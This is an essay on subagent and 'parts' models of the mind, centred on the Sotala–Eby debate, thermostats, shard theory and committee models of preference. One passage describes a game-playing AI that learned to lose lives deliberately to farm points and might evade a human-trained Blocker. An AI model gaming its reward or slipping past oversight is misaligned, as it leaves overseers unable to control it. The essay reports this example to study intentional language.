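Someone who hears a neuron called an agent because it holds its activity near a set point may expect it to be persistent or cunning, but having a set point doesn't make it either. This is over-attribution, expecting more flexibility or foresight from a system than it has because it is described in terms of beliefs and desires. Sotala's critic briefly warned about it in May 2019. That October PJ Eby, a longtime LessWrong contributor who helps clients change their habits, developed the warning into a full argument.

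Eby was commenting on Sotala's *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* (2019), which introduces IFS by designing a robot. The robot keeps a record of situations that led to damage, and a "fear model" raises an alarm when it detects something similar. Subprograms called managers learn to predict what would set off the alarm and prevent it. Others, called firefighters, get the robot out of the situation once the alarm has gone off. Sotala wanted to show that something like IFS could emerge from ordinary machine learning, though he warned that there was little peer-reviewed evidence for the therapy. Eby did not object to the machine learning, but he thought it made the idea of "parts" unnecessary.

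### The ice cube under the thermostat

Eby wrote that if we think of a thermostat as wanting the house at a certain temperature, we will be confused when somebody puts an ice cube or a teapot underneath it. Like the lamp in the earlier example, the ice cube makes the sensor's reading wrong, so the heater keeps running in a room that is already warm. The word "wants" suggests that the thermostat would notice the heat and turn the heater off.

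Eby thought that people make the same mistake about themselves. In IFS, an "exile" is a part that holds painful memories. A client who thinks of an exile as a struggling child may spend months trying to help it cope. In Eby's view, the exile is only a built-in tendency to seek care by showing distress, which will never learn to do anything else, so the client would do better to use a different ability.

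Sotala answered that the ice cube wouldn't fool him or Eby, because both know roughly how thermostats work. Biologists likewise say that evolution "selects" traits without imagining that it has intentions. He agreed that the ice cube would mislead someone who knew nothing about the mechanism. That seems a large concession, because almost everyone is in this position with their own mind. The intentional stance is most useful to people who don't know how something works, but they are also the least able to tell when it will fail.

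Sotala gave an example from his own work. He had described the robot's subagents as doing the learning themselves. By October he thought it was better to say that the whole system learns which subsystem to activate, and he admitted that his own wording had slightly misled him, even though he had designed the robot.

### Do parts make a mind simpler?

Eby's main complaint was theoretical. He wrote that "dividing people into lots of mini-people isn't a reduction", meaning that it doesn't explain a complicated thing by simpler ones. This is close to the old worry about homunculi. Eby didn't object to dividing up the mind as such, and said IFS would be a real reduction if it claimed that brains have a few specialised modules for behaviours such as hiding.

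Sotala wrote a long summary of Eby's criticisms to check that he had understood them. Eby called it excellent but made two corrections. Sotala had taken him to claim that each mini-person in IFS is as complex as a whole psyche. Eby said that the parts could be simpler, since each has only some of the person's concerns, but that dividing up the concerns doesn't explain how anything pursues a concern. Similarly, splitting a firm's staff into sales and accounts gives each department less to worry about, but it doesn't explain how anyone in accounts can add. Sotala had also taken him to claim that IFS assumes separate brain hardware for every part. Eby said that IFS only seems to imply this, because it treats parts as things that act and that a therapist can negotiate with.

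Sotala could reply that his subagents were simpler than people by definition. He had borrowed another writer's definition of an agent, which requires three things:

- **Values.** These can be a full ranking of outcomes, or merely implicit in a table that lists an action for each input.
- **A model of the world.** This can be as little as the current sensor reading.
- **A search process.** This can be as little as looking up the reading in the table.

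The definition counts a thermostat as literally an agent, which the writer who proposed it considered an advantage. Breaking a person down into agents like these would certainly be a reduction. But if a lookup table is enough to make something an agent, calling it one gives us no reason to expect it to search for anything. Eby had tried replacing "agent" with "thing that tries to prevent or achieve something", and then asked how and when such a thing tries, and how it knows what to try. For a thermostat, we can answer all of these questions from its table without using the word "agent".

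In Eby's own model, evolution supplied a fairly small number of what he called mental muscles, such as punishing, protesting and defending one's ego, and experience supplies rules about when to use each one and on whom. On this view, an inner critic is the ability to punish others, used on oneself.

He gave an example from his own life, in which his mother yelled at him for being too relaxed about something important and he learned that taking a thing seriously means being stressed about it. Later, trying to calm down about serious projects did little good, because the rule implied that being calm meant not caring enough. He said the rule stopped affecting him once he imagined a mother who didn't believe it and just asked him to work for an hour a day before dinner and show her the result. He doubted that negotiating with a "manager" based on his mother would have helped much, since any solution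 without stress would have meant that he was a bad person.

If an inner critic is an agent, it might agree to take up some other job, but if it is a mental muscle, it can only criticise, and only its triggers can change. Eby also pointed out that people can often make a critical inner voice less upsetting by imagining the same words in a squeaky tone, which he thought would make no sense if an agent wanted to criticise them. This isn't very strong evidence, because a real critic with a squeaky voice would be easier to ignore too. A better test would be whether the criticism then came back in another form. An agent that wanted to criticise would look for another way to get its message across, whereas a triggered memory would probably just become less upsetting.

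Sotala's best defence of the IFS categories was that they predict conflict. Managers dread losing control when a firefighter ends pain regardless of the consequences, such as by drinking, so the two tend to oppose each other. Sotala thought simple reinforcement wouldn't predict this, since the same system would be both treating disgrace as bad and reinforcing the behaviour that causes it.

Eby replied that reinforcement predicts this. The relief from a drink comes at once and the disgrace comes later, so the drinking habit gets stronger. The same person may also have learned as a child to punish themselves, perhaps because it made their parents less likely to do so. Nothing in the brain checks that these two habits are consistent. Sotala had been arguing only against one unified learning system and accepted many local ones. By the end, he and Eby more or less agreed on the mechanism.

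### A part for every behaviour

Eby also objected that we can explain any behaviour by positing a part that wants it. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* shows how easily this can happen. In its example, Eric learned in childhood that disagreeing with people was unsafe, so he developed a protector that says yes to every request. As an adult, he ends up with too much to do. A second protector then keeps him away from people who might ask him for things. When this isn't enough, a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for breaking his promises.

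The story is coherent, but a man who says yes to everything would probably get exhausted anyway. If Eric had stayed full of energy, we could have explained that just as well by a part that wanted to keep his promises. To show that the exhaustion serves to protect him, we would need an effect that overwork alone wouldn't produce. For example, his energy might return as soon as nobody could ask him for anything new, even though he still had all the old work to do.

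Eby thought that learned rules are more informative because they exclude more outcomes. In his own work, he first has clients bring the same thought to mind several times to see whether the same feeling follows automatically. If it doesn't, his proposed rule is wrong. But someone could also invent a rule after the fact by supposing that an unnoticed trigger was present. The advantage comes from naming a trigger that somebody can test, which an IFS therapist could in principle do too.

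People who practise IFS deny that they make the parts up. *What Is Going On In IFS?* describes a client who looks inside for whatever is sabotaging their relationship and finds a snake called Sabby, who says she has been protecting them from heartbreak. The client is supposed to discover Sabby and her answer to a proposed bargain, rather than make them up. In the 2019 debate, another LessWrong user reported that parts answer questions in plain English and that the answers can be startling and true.

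Eby answered that people can surprise themselves without having any parts. He sometimes hears himself give an answer he didn't know he had. Years earlier, he had warned that people can make almost any model of the brain "come true" by acting as though it were. If he is right, a conversation with Sabby shows that a mind can supply a snake's half of a dialogue, as a novelist can, but it doesn't show that anything snake-like was active before the session. Sabby's answers would be better evidence if they let someone predict what the client will do the following week.

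### Debugging a program

Eby compared a person with a bad habit to a program with a bug. He argued that a programmer can't see what the program is actually doing as long as they think of it as doing what they meant it to do.

Suppose a shop's program is meant to add up the prices in a basket, but starts from the second item. The programmer who wrote it may read the faulty line several times and see "add up all the prices", because that is what they meant it to do. They will find the bug sooner if they forget what the program is for, put in three items at £1, £10 and £100, and notice that the total is £110.

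This seems to conflict with McCarthy's advice that a programmer can find a fault by asking what a program wrongly believes, but McCarthy's question is about the program's actual state. We could say that the shop's program believes the basket is worth £110, which points us towards the missing pound. Assuming that a program must have the beliefs it needs to do its job well makes the fault harder to find. Dennett's procedure starts with this assumption, since it asks which beliefs a system *ought* to have.

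So talking about beliefs needn't prevent debugging, and Sotala thought that IFS uses such talk well. IFS therapists ask a protective part what it fears would happen if it stopped doing its job. According to Sotala, another therapy uses basically the same question to bring out a client's unspoken predictions. In his example from that therapy, a man named Richard turned out to expect people to reject him if he was confident. The question is about what the client's mind predicts, whether or not the prediction is sensible.

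IFS also assumes that every part means well. Eby's comparison with a bug has more force here, because a bug doesn't mean well. Eby preferred to tell clients that they had learned a habit because it was the best thing they could do at the time. This explanation is just as kind, and it doesn't suggest that anything is still looking after their interests.

### What the intentional description is good for

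Sotala's main reply was that intentional and mechanical descriptions often mean the same thing. In his intentional example, a manager scans the surroundings for threats and acts when it finds a possible sign of one. In the mechanical version, a record links certain sensory inputs with past harm and with a response, and the system makes that response when similar inputs arrive. He thought the mechanical version just describes how the intentional one is implemented. Eby replied that this was his point, because reductionism is all about how things are implemented.

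The shorter description can still make something important easier to see. Sotala gave the example of a program that learned to play the video game Road Runner. It learned to lose a life at the right moment so that it could repeat the first level, where it earned more points than on the second. Researchers therefore added a second program, the Blocker, which had learned from a human overseer which actions to prevent. They observed that the player might still find ways of dying that "fool" the Blocker because those ways look different from the examples the Blocker was trained on.

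"Fool" is an intentional word, and it draws attention to the real danger that the Blocker may fail in unfamiliar cases. Inferring that the player studies the Blocker and works out its weaknesses would be over-attribution. The researchers prevented this misunderstanding by explaining that the player finds new ways of dying through random exploration, and a reader who knows that can safely use the word.

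Sotala also asked what people would believe if they didn't believe in parts. He thought it was better to say that somebody drinks because a firefighter is reacting to a painful memory than to say they are too stupid or irresponsible to stop. He is probably right, because the first explanation at least directs attention to what happens just before the person drinks. Eby's rules do this too, so the argument favors IFS over popular opinion but not over Eby's rules.

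### The alliance in numbers

Sotala's robot with three subagents can be used to check whether the two descriptions make the same predictions. "Masochist" always votes for poking the stove, "cook" votes for cookies, and "safety" wants only to keep the robot's finger off the stove. Sotala didn't give an exact voting rule for this robot, so the figures here are only an illustration. They assume that each subagent has one vote, the option with the most votes wins, and the robot settles ties at random.

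| "Cook" votes for | "Safety" votes for | Result | Chance of the stove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookies | Cookies | Cookies win by two votes to one | 0 |
| Cookies | Daydreaming | Three-way tie | 1/3 |
| Daydreaming | Cookies | Three-way tie | 1/3 |
| Daydreaming | Daydreaming | Daydreaming wins by two votes to one | 0 |

At first "cook" votes for cookies and "safety" votes at random for either cookies or daydreaming, so the robot pokes the stove one time in six. The robot never gets burned when "safety" votes for cookies, but it gets burned a third of the time when "safety" votes for daydreaming. Reinforcement therefore produces the "alliance" with "cook", even though "safety" has no information about "cook" and predicts nothing.

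The alliance depends on the voting rule. "Building up to an Internal Family Systems model" has an earlier version of the story where the robot picks the winner by lottery, with chances proportional to the votes. In a single draw, the stove would win with probability 1/3 whatever "safety" did, so "safety" would have nothing to learn from. But that robot acts only on an intention that wins several draws in a row.

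Suppose that two in a row are enough and that "safety" votes for cookies. Let *a* be the chance that the stove wins overall if it has just won a draw, and *b* the chance if cookies have just won one. Then:

- a = 1/3 + (2/3) × b
- b = (1/3) × a

This gives a = 3/7 and b = 1/7, so before the first draw the stove's chance is (1/3) × (3/7) + (2/3) × (1/7) = 5/21, or about 24%. If "safety" votes for daydreaming instead, the three options are equally likely and the stove's chance is 33%. The difference is big enough for "safety" to learn from, though probably more slowly than under the first rule.

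Under the first rule, the habit also leads to burns if "cook" later switches to daydreaming. A planner that knew about the switch would adjust at once and never get burned. With a trained habit, the stove will win a third of the time until the habit changes. If breaking the habit takes three burns, it will take nine votes on average.

A planner that hadn't been told about the switch would do nearly as well as one that had. Cookies always win when "cook" and "safety" both vote for them, so the first time cookies lose, a planner that understands the voting rule can infer that "cook" has changed its vote. The stove and daydreaming are equally likely to win that first time, so the planner gets burned at most once, and half the time not at all.

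A harmless round of daydreaming is the best test of whether "safety" is a planner or a habit. It gives a planner a reason to change its vote, but it makes a habit slightly stronger, because "safety" voted for cookies and nothing bad happened.

Whether the word "alliance" misleads us depends on what we take "safety" to believe. If we think it believes that "cook" will vote for cookies, we will expect it to notice when "cook" stops. If we think it believes only that voting for cookies keeps the finger safe, we may expect it to keep voting for them until the finger has been burned a few times. Sotala's explanation comes closer to the second, but "alliance" suggests the first, since human allies monitor each other. His claim that the mechanical and intentional descriptions give the same predictions holds only while "cook" keeps voting for cookies. As Shah argued about AI systems, a description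 that fits familiar situations may not fit new ones.

Neither Sotala nor Eby tested whether people make this mistake. An experimenter could easily do so by telling one group about the alliance and another about the voting habit, then asking both what will happen once "cook" changes its vote.

### Procrastinators who hated their jobs

The most appealing evidence for treating parts of the mind as agents came from someone who had talked with participants at workshops run by the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning techniques. Participants often complained of akrasia, or acting against their better judgement. They typically said that the automatic side of their mind was too stupid to understand that work mattered, and they wanted tools to force it to obey. This person would suggest that they treat the akrasia as an intelligent agent with its own goals and ask why it might be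 right. Participants then realised that they hated their jobs and that working harder would make their lives worse.

Over-attribution seems to have helped here. Perhaps nothing inside these people was intelligently protecting them from their jobs, but supposing that something was led them to notice a fact they had overlooked.

The evidence is anecdotal and comes from the person who suggested the exercise. They said the pattern came up over and over, but also that they were simplifying. They didn't say how many participants had no such realisation, or whether those who did were better off a year later. They also didn't compare the participants with people who tried something else. Asking the participants what might be good about *not* working harder, without mentioning parts, could have led to the same answer.

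Eby said he gets there by another route. He has clients imagine that they got their wish and are now working harder, and they notice that they feel awful. He added that looking for a sensible motive sometimes misleads people. Someone may believe that they aren't a good person unless they work more, so every thought of work makes them feel guilty. They then avoid work because they are avoiding the guilt. If they ask what their akrasia wants, they may decide it wants a better job, leave their current one, and start procrastinating again at the next.

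The two sides also disagreed about how the idea of parts affects people's sense of control. Eby thought that people who believe inner agents cause their behaviour feel less in charge of it and can more easily disown their desires. The person from the workshops had found the opposite, because they regarded all the parts as themselves. Sotala said that thinking in terms of rules tempted him to dismiss his bad habits as irrational, whereas thinking in terms of parts made him ask whether there was a good reason for them. These reports may all be accurate, since the idea may affect people differently.

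It is also hard to know why the therapy works when it does. Sotala quoted an IFS textbook as saying that many therapists succeed while treating the parts only as a useful metaphor, although its author recommended treating them as people. A few days after replying to Eby, Sotala paid closer attention to what he did in practice. He began to suspect that much of his "IFS" had really been direct work on memories, because his own parts had never seemed much like people. If he couldn't tell how far his own success depended on thinking in terms of agents, we can't learn much about it from other people's success stories either.

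### Habitual subagents and shards

Sotala did have a way to mark which parts plan. "Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans" distinguishes goal-directed subsystems, which choose by comparing predicted outcomes, from habitual ones, which respond to a cue in a way that practice has strengthened. It takes the distinction from work by the neuroscientist Peter Redgrave and his colleagues.

The same behaviour can move between habitual and goal-directed control. A learner driver has to think about steering, while an experienced one steers out of habit and can hold a conversation at the same time. If somebody steps into the road, the experienced driver switches back to goal-directed control, though this takes a moment. Stress pushes behaviour towards habit. Rats under chronic stress tend to keep making a familiar response even when it no longer brings anything they want. So whether we over-attribute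 when we expect foresight from part of a mind can depend on how well practised the behaviour is and how stressed the person is.

Sotala's advice about habits also fits Eby's view rather well. Sotala described someone who looks at their phone whenever they are bored, and called the neural pattern behind this a subagent that reacts to boredom. He recommended retraining the habit rather than bargaining with it. The person should first practise noticing the urge, then repeat a pleasant alternative, such as smiling and attending to nice sensations in the body, until the new habit replaces the old one. This would work just as well if nobody had called the habit an agent.

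In January 2023, the AI researcher Lawrence Chan told Sotala that "habitual subagents" was an odd phrase, because "agent" implies at least some pursuit of goals. Chan, who had just written a critical summary of shard theory, thought Sotala's model was closer to that theory than to most models with subagents. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed shard theory to explain how people and AI systems come to have values. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts.

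Shard theory's standard example is a baby who likes juice. If remembering juice has led the baby to make plans that ended in more juice, reinforcement will strengthen the shard that brings up the memory. The shard doesn't plan by default. Suppose drawing the baby's attention to a nearby juice pouch would work even better, but this has never happened. A planner might think of it, but the shard is no more likely to do it than any other random action. This is the same kind of test as the robot's harmless round of daydreaming.

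Sotala largely accepted Chan's point. He said this was why he had drifted towards words like "subsystems" and "parts" later in his series, and that he might have renamed the series if he had thought of a better name. He still saw some use in "subagents" because, unlike the blander words, it steers readers away from the idea that a person is a single rational agent.

Avoiding the word "agent" has its own risks. In *ricraz's shortform*, ricraz complained that shard theory is hardly a theory, because it mostly restates the common assumption that neural networks are just sets of heuristics. ricraz was more interested in subagents that are built from heuristics but pursue goals to a greater degree, and thought that advocates of shard theory go out of their way to avoid this idea. Another critic, in *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, wrote that the theory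 ought to be useful but had probably caused more mistakes than progress so far. This critic had once expected that a shard more capable of pursuing goals would eventually take control from the others. Chan's summary lists that possibility among the theory's own claims, so shard theory allows for shards that plan. But someone who had learned to think of shards only as simple influences might make the reverse of the over-attribution mistake and fail to predict such a takeover.

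### If people aren't agents

Another LessWrong commenter thought that the search for inner agents rests on a false assumption, that an agent must be behind whatever people do. When people notice that they aren't doing what an agent with their goals would do, they conclude that there must be other agents inside them. According to the commenter, they should conclude instead that they aren't agents. People often act like agents, and it is often useful to think of them that way, but some of what they do serves no goal, either theirs or a part's.

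On this view, people are too quick to attribute agency to parts of themselves. Someone who lies awake worrying need not have a part that wants to worry. The worry may come from processes that neither they nor anything else inside them controls.

Sotala replied that he was making the same point in different words. He had said all along that humans are not *unified* agents, and he was happy to say "internal processes" instead of "parts". But he slightly overstated their agreement, since the commenter denied that the processes have goals, while Sotala went on to defend describing some of them as if they did.

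The commenter's argument shows that irrational behaviour alone is no evidence for inner agents. A thermostat heats a warm room when there is an ice cube under it, and nobody concludes that a second thermostat wants the room to be hot. Another commenter, who had spent two years giving emotional support to survivors of severe childhood trauma, reported that some of them switched between distinct personalities, often before they knew it themselves. But if one of these personalities pursues its own aims and tries something else when its first attempt fails, we have a reason to call it an agent, whether or not the person has acted irrationally.

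Most people report nothing so dramatic. One participant in the same discussion said he experienced himself as a coherent person made of parts that don't behave like persons. Sotala said he didn't really experience his own parts as full personalities either. They seemed more like shards of belief and expectation, and the therapy worked less well for him when he deliberately tried to treat them as people.

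## How strategic wholes can be made of parts that do not plan

In 2019, Sotala's critic conceded that fragments of a mind might amount to real strategy if they activated one another in a long enough chain. Neither of them knew whether human minds contain such chains. But several writers have described systems of simple, interacting parts, which help show what the parts would need to contribute.

### Controllers that change each other's targets

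The control theorist William Powers, whose account of the thermostat's goal von Glasersfeld adopted, argued in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973) that the nervous system is a hierarchy of feedback controllers. Only the lowest ones act on muscles. A higher controller changes the set points of the controllers below it, which then vary their output as needed to reach the new targets. Minsky's Builder, by comparison, only switches other agents on and off.

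A house could have a hierarchy with two levels. Suppose a second device measures the humidity of the air and can turn the thermostat's dial. Once an hour, it follows this rule:

- if the humidity is above 55%, turn the dial up by 1 degree;
- if the humidity is below 45%, turn the dial down by 1 degree;
- otherwise, leave the dial alone.

This works because warm air can hold more water, so heating a room lowers its relative humidity if the amount of water in the air stays the same. Suppose wet laundry raises the humidity to 60% in a room at 20 °C. After an hour, the device turns the dial to 21 °C, and the humidity falls to about 56%. An hour later it turns the dial to 22 °C, the humidity falls to 53%, and the dial stays there. The humidity controller is not connected to the heater, and the thermostat has no information about humidity.

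Two levels of control can also correct an error that one level cannot. Suppose a lamp makes the thermostat's sensor read 4 degrees high, so that the room settles at 16 °C when the dial is set to 20. If the humidity was 50% at 20 °C, it rises to about 64% as the room cools. The humidity controller then turns the dial up three times, to 23, and the room settles near 19 °C with the humidity at 53%. A planner who understood the problem would have turned the dial to 24, but the two controllers recover about three of the four lost degrees without any information about the lamp.

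The thermostat and humidity controller still can't warm the room if a cooler is wired in the heater's place. The room gets colder and damper, so the humidity controller keeps turning up the dial, but this can never switch the cooler off. A third controller could fix this by reversing the thermostat's connection to the switch whenever the error kept growing. The system could then change its policy, still without predicting anything.

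There is some evidence that people have a level like this. In a typical experiment from Powers's tradition, a participant moves a handle to keep a cursor on a target while a computer pushes the cursor away. A simulated feedback loop can reproduce the handle's movements very closely, which supports feedback control but not a hierarchy, because one loop is enough. In 1989, Richard Marken and Powers described what happens when the computer suddenly reverses the effect of the handle. For roughly half a second, participants drive the cursor further and further from the target, like the thermostat with its cooler, and then they adjust. We would expect this if a slower controller corrects a faster one, although a single system that was slow to detect the reversal might do much the same.

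The evidence for the highest levels of the hierarchy is much weaker. Powers proposed nine levels, with "principles" and "system concepts" at the top. He relied heavily on reflection about his own experience to identify them, and he considered the list provisional.

### Where foresight comes in

Adding more controllers of this kind makes error correction more robust, but it doesn't produce planning. Powers suggested that planning might use what he called the imagination connection. Normally, a higher controller sends a set point to a lower one, which acts until its perception matches. In imagination, a remembered perception goes straight back up to the higher controller, as though the lower one had already succeeded. The system can then try out a set point without acting.

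The humidity controller could do something similar with three extra parts. A *store* holds records from earlier damp days, which give a humidity of 56% at 21 °C, 53% at 22 °C and 50% at 23 °C. A *loop* goes through the records in order, and a *comparer* checks each figure against 55%. The controller can now turn the dial to 22 without trying 21 first. It predicts the results of several actions and chooses between them, so it plans in the weaker sense of "strategic". None of the three parts plans on its own, since the store is only a list and the loop and the comparer would work the same way on any list of numbers.

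The planning here belongs to the humidity controller, because that is the smallest part of the house that can make the prediction and the comparison by itself. The controller is part of the heating system, so parts of larger systems can plan. The same test could apply to a mind. If a subagent can make and compare predictions by itself, the strategy belongs to the subagent, but if it has to use machinery that serves the whole mind, it makes more sense to attribute the strategy to the person.

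Jan Kulveit, who studies systems made up of humans and AIs, described a more ambitious account of foresight to Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024). He was explaining active inference, a neuroscience theory which claims that the brain constantly predicts what its senses will detect and acts to make some of those predictions come true. Someone who predicts that they will soon be holding a cup of tea can make that prediction come true by picking one up. Higher layers of the brain predict the cup in the hand, and lower layers fill in how far each muscle should stretch.

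On this account, evolution has fixed some predictions, such as the one about body temperature, so that they don't change when the body gets cold. They work much like set points. Kulveit guesses that evolution connected an old control system of this kind to a general-purpose predictor. A person then learns that they usually wear a sweater when it is 10 °C outside, and this expectation leads them to pick one up on the way out. Taking a sweater before feeling cold requires foresight, which the old control system can't provide alone because it only responds to present errors. A predictor without fixed predictions, in turn, wouldn't favor being warm.

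Kulveit stressed that active inference is unfinished and that its claims about action are more controversial than its claims about perception. Filan also doubted that perception and action could be as alike as the theory suggests. Someone who expects to see a cup shouldn't be able to satisfy that expectation by looking at a picture of one. A thermostat goes wrong in roughly this way when a lamp warms its sensor.

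### Drives that compete for votes

Powers arranged his controllers in levels. Slime Mold Time Mold's *The Mind in the Wheel* (2025), a series of essays by pseudonymous bloggers, describes controllers that compete on a single level. Each drive, such as hunger, fear or fatigue, is a "governor" that acts to keep one quantity near its set point. The governors vote on what to do next, and stronger governors have more votes.

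For example, suppose a governor's votes equal its error multiplied by its strength. If hunger has an error of 4, fear has an error of 3, and both have a strength of 1, the animal eats. If fear has a strength of 2 instead, it gets six votes to hunger's four, and the animal hides. Slime Mold Time Mold explain much of personality this way. A brave person has a weak fear governor. Someone who lets their flat get filthy and then cleans it all at once has a cleanliness governor that is slow to react but makes large corrections.

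The essays argue that governors don't learn how valuable actions are. For example, a mouse might live in a cage with a red lever that warms the cage and a blue lever that cools it. When the cage gets too hot, the mouse tries the red lever, which makes things worse, so it gives that lever a value of −1. The blue lever helps and gets +1, so the mouse keeps pressing it until the cage is too cold and the lever's value has fallen to 0. The freezing mouse then presses neither lever, because neither has a positive value. It would do better to learn that the red lever raises the temperature and the blue lever lowers it.

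This is a good objection to the idea that a mouse stores only one value per lever, but a mouse could store separate values for hot and cold cages. Slime Mold Time Mold reply that the mouse would then need thousands of values, for sunny days, breezy days, and days when the laboratory staff talk too loudly. That seems to overstate the problem, since a learner can also discover that noise doesn't affect what the levers do.

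It isn't entirely clear whether the governors plan. In the mouse example, a governor votes against the blue lever when pressing it would make the mouse too cold, so it seems to anticipate a result. Later in the essay, however, each governor runs a standard learning rule on its own error, which is closer to the habit of the rat with two levers. A fever could show the difference because it temporarily raises the set point for body temperature. Suppose the set point rises from 37 °C to 39 °C while the mouse is at 38 °C. A governor that has learned "at 38 °C, the blue lever reduces my error" would keep voting for the blue lever, while one that has learned "the blue lever lowers the temperature" would stop at once.

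The best evidence for governors comes from the body. Healthy people keep their temperature close to 37 °C and the potassium in their blood near 4 millimoles per litre, so something must be regulating these quantities. But this doesn't show that similar governors exist for shame or status, and Slime Mold Time Mold admit that nobody knows what units danger is measured in. Their case for voting and for the theory of personality rests mainly on imagined people and animals. Powers's theory has better experimental support, though mostly for simple tasks like following a cursor.

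### A dot with several goals

moridinamael, a LessWrong user, wrote a program to see how much behaviour a few simple goals could produce, and described it in *Complex Behavior from Simple (Sub)Agents* (2019). A dot moves about on a flat surface. The dot wants nothing itself, but it has several "goal-like subagents", each of which wants to reach or avoid a particular place. At every step, the program considers ten random moves of the same length. Each goal reports how good or bad it expects the results to be, and the program makes the move with the highest single report. After the dot reaches a place, the goal of getting there weakens for a while and then gradually recovers.

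With three places to reach and one to avoid slightly, the dot travels from place to place, sometimes doubling back. It looks as though it is doing its rounds, but the program contains no route. moridinamael then tried some changes:

- A much stronger aversion to the place the dot avoids stops it from ever reaching one of the others, because the way there passes too close.
- A weak attraction to an object that moves with the dot, like a phone in a pocket, makes it zigzag and return to places it has just visited.
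- A powerful new goal draws the dot away from all its old ones.
- If the program adds the reports together and doesn't just follow the highest, the dot settles in one spot and stays there.

The last change alters only the central rule, not the goals, so the dot's behaviour depends on both. Complicated behaviour isn't necessarily strategic. A planner that wanted to reach the place behind the obstacle would take a longer way round, but the dot does this only if somebody gives it an intermediate goal. moridinamael also let the dot look two moves ahead and saw no clear difference, perhaps because two short steps are too few to get round anything.

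moridinamael didn't claim to have proved anything about people. The main improvement moridinamael wanted was to let the dot be wrong about how good or bad a result would be, as people often are. The model also had no way for one goal to serve another, and moridinamael thought that adding this would mean making the goals cleverer, not the dot. A goal such as "be strong and healthy" might create a nearer goal, such as "work out today", and lend it some of its own strength. This resembles Powers's hierarchy, where a higher controller acts by setting targets for lower ones.

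### A parliament and a committee with vetoes

Sotala compares the mind to a parliament. A parliament acts as one agent when it passes a law, but predicting which law it will pass requires a model of its members, whose parties may have different priorities.

| Party | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Roads | Schools | Tax cuts |
| B | Schools | Tax cuts | Roads |
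| C | Tax cuts | Roads | Schools |

In the parliament, roads beat schools two votes to one, schools beat tax cuts two to one, and tax cuts beat roads two to one. No single ranking fits all these results, so someone who treated the parliament as one agent with one set of preferences would get at least one vote wrong. Someone who knew each party's ranking could predict every vote. Real members of parliament plan, but three machines with fixed rankings would produce the same votes.

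A system with circular preferences can waste its resources on one swap after another and end up back where it started. In "Why Subagents?" (2019), John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, described a kind of committee that avoids this by making no change unless every member agrees. In his example, one member cares only about getting pepperoni on a pizza and the other only about mushrooms.

| Pizza | Pepperoni member's score | Mushroom member's score |
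|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The committee accepts a swap if it raises at least one member's score and lowers neither. It will exchange plain cheese for any of the other pizzas, and a pizza with either topping for one with both. It won't exchange mushroom for pepperoni or pepperoni for mushroom, because either swap would lower one member's score. The pizza it ends up with therefore depends on which one somebody offers it first.

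This differs from indifference between the two toppings. An indifferent person would trade a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni pizza plus a penny, but the committee would refuse as long as the mushroom member doesn't care about pennies.

Wentworth showed that if there are finitely many options and the preferences contain no cycles, some committee with vetoes can represent them. He took this as theoretical support for the idea that people have many subagents that have competing wants and constantly negotiate.

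But the members of his committee only rank options. They have no senses, no memory and no way of acting, so they do even less than a thermostat. They don't negotiate, since each just blocks any swap that lowers its score. The result shows that a system with certain preferences behaves *as if* it contained such a committee. A single person who stubbornly prefers whatever they already have might behave the same way.

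### When the members can make deals

Wentworth changed his mind four years later. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with David Lorell, he credited "Nate" with convincing him that a committee with vetoes misses out on deals that would benefit all its members. The new example has more toppings, and these scores for three of them:

| Pizza | David's score | John's score |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
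| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Before any offers arrive, they could agree to give up their vetoes.

To see how both can gain, suppose David and John are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. Somebody offers them anchovy if they start with mushroom, and pepperoni if they start with anchovy. With the vetoes, they keep what they have, so David's average score is (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and John's is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. Without the vetoes, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni, so David's average rises to (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5 and John's to (1 + 3)/2 = 2.

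The agreement can be unfair if one kind of offer is much more common. Suppose they start with anchovy three times in four. David's average is then 2.5 with the vetoes but 2.25 without them. *Why Not Subagents?* solves this by leaving part of the agreement to chance. If David gives up his veto with probability one third, the chance of ending up with anchovy stays at three quarters, and the remaining quarter changes from mushroom to pepperoni. Both averages rise by 0.25.

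Wentworth and Lorell argue that members who can make such agreements will keep doing so until the group acts like a single agent with one complete ranking. But members need foresight to make them, because they have to estimate which offers are coming and decide whether giving something up now will be worth it later. Members that only compare the pizza they have with the pizza on offer would never make these agreements.

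*Why Not Subagents?* acknowledges the difficulty that its members ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they make the agreement. It suggests that something else might do the planning for them, such as a designer, evolution, or the training of an AI system. Parts of a mind that can plan and make binding agreements have a reason to merge into one agent, so lasting inner conflict may be easier to explain if the parts can't plan. But planners may also fail to reach an agreement if they disagree about which offers are likely or can't hold each other to their promises.

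### Theories that want strategic parts

Some researchers want a theory in which the parts can do more than rank options or correct errors. In 2024, Kulveit proposed a research programme on "hierarchical agency". Game theory describes how agents at the same level interact, for example by bargaining or making threats. Kulveit wants a comparable mathematical theory of how an agent, such as a company, interacts with the agents it is made of, such as its departments. Such a theory would let us take the intentional stance towards both at the same time.

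Richard Ngo complained that shard theory neglects parts capable of pursuing goals. In his later "Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency" (2025), he looks for one account that would apply to goals within a person, whole people, and groups. He thinks this account must model how goals interact strategically.

One of Ngo's examples shows why it is hard to combine two goals into one. Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible and value every extra cake equally. Suppose they form a single agent that maximises a weighted average of their utilities, with a weight of 0.51 for Alice and 0.49 for Bob. If there are ten cakes, Alice gets them all, because that scores 5.1 and an even split scores only 5. If Bob's weight is higher, he gets all ten. If the weights are equal, every division scores 5, and the combined agent is indifferent between them.

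Other rules can do better, such as maximising Alice's cakes multiplied by Bob's. This gives them five each, because 5 × 5 is more than 6 × 4 or 10 × 0. Alice and Bob could also toss a coin once to decide whose wishes the combined agent will follow, which gives each of them five cakes on average. But the loser then has a strong reason to back out, so the agreement depends on how well it is enforced.

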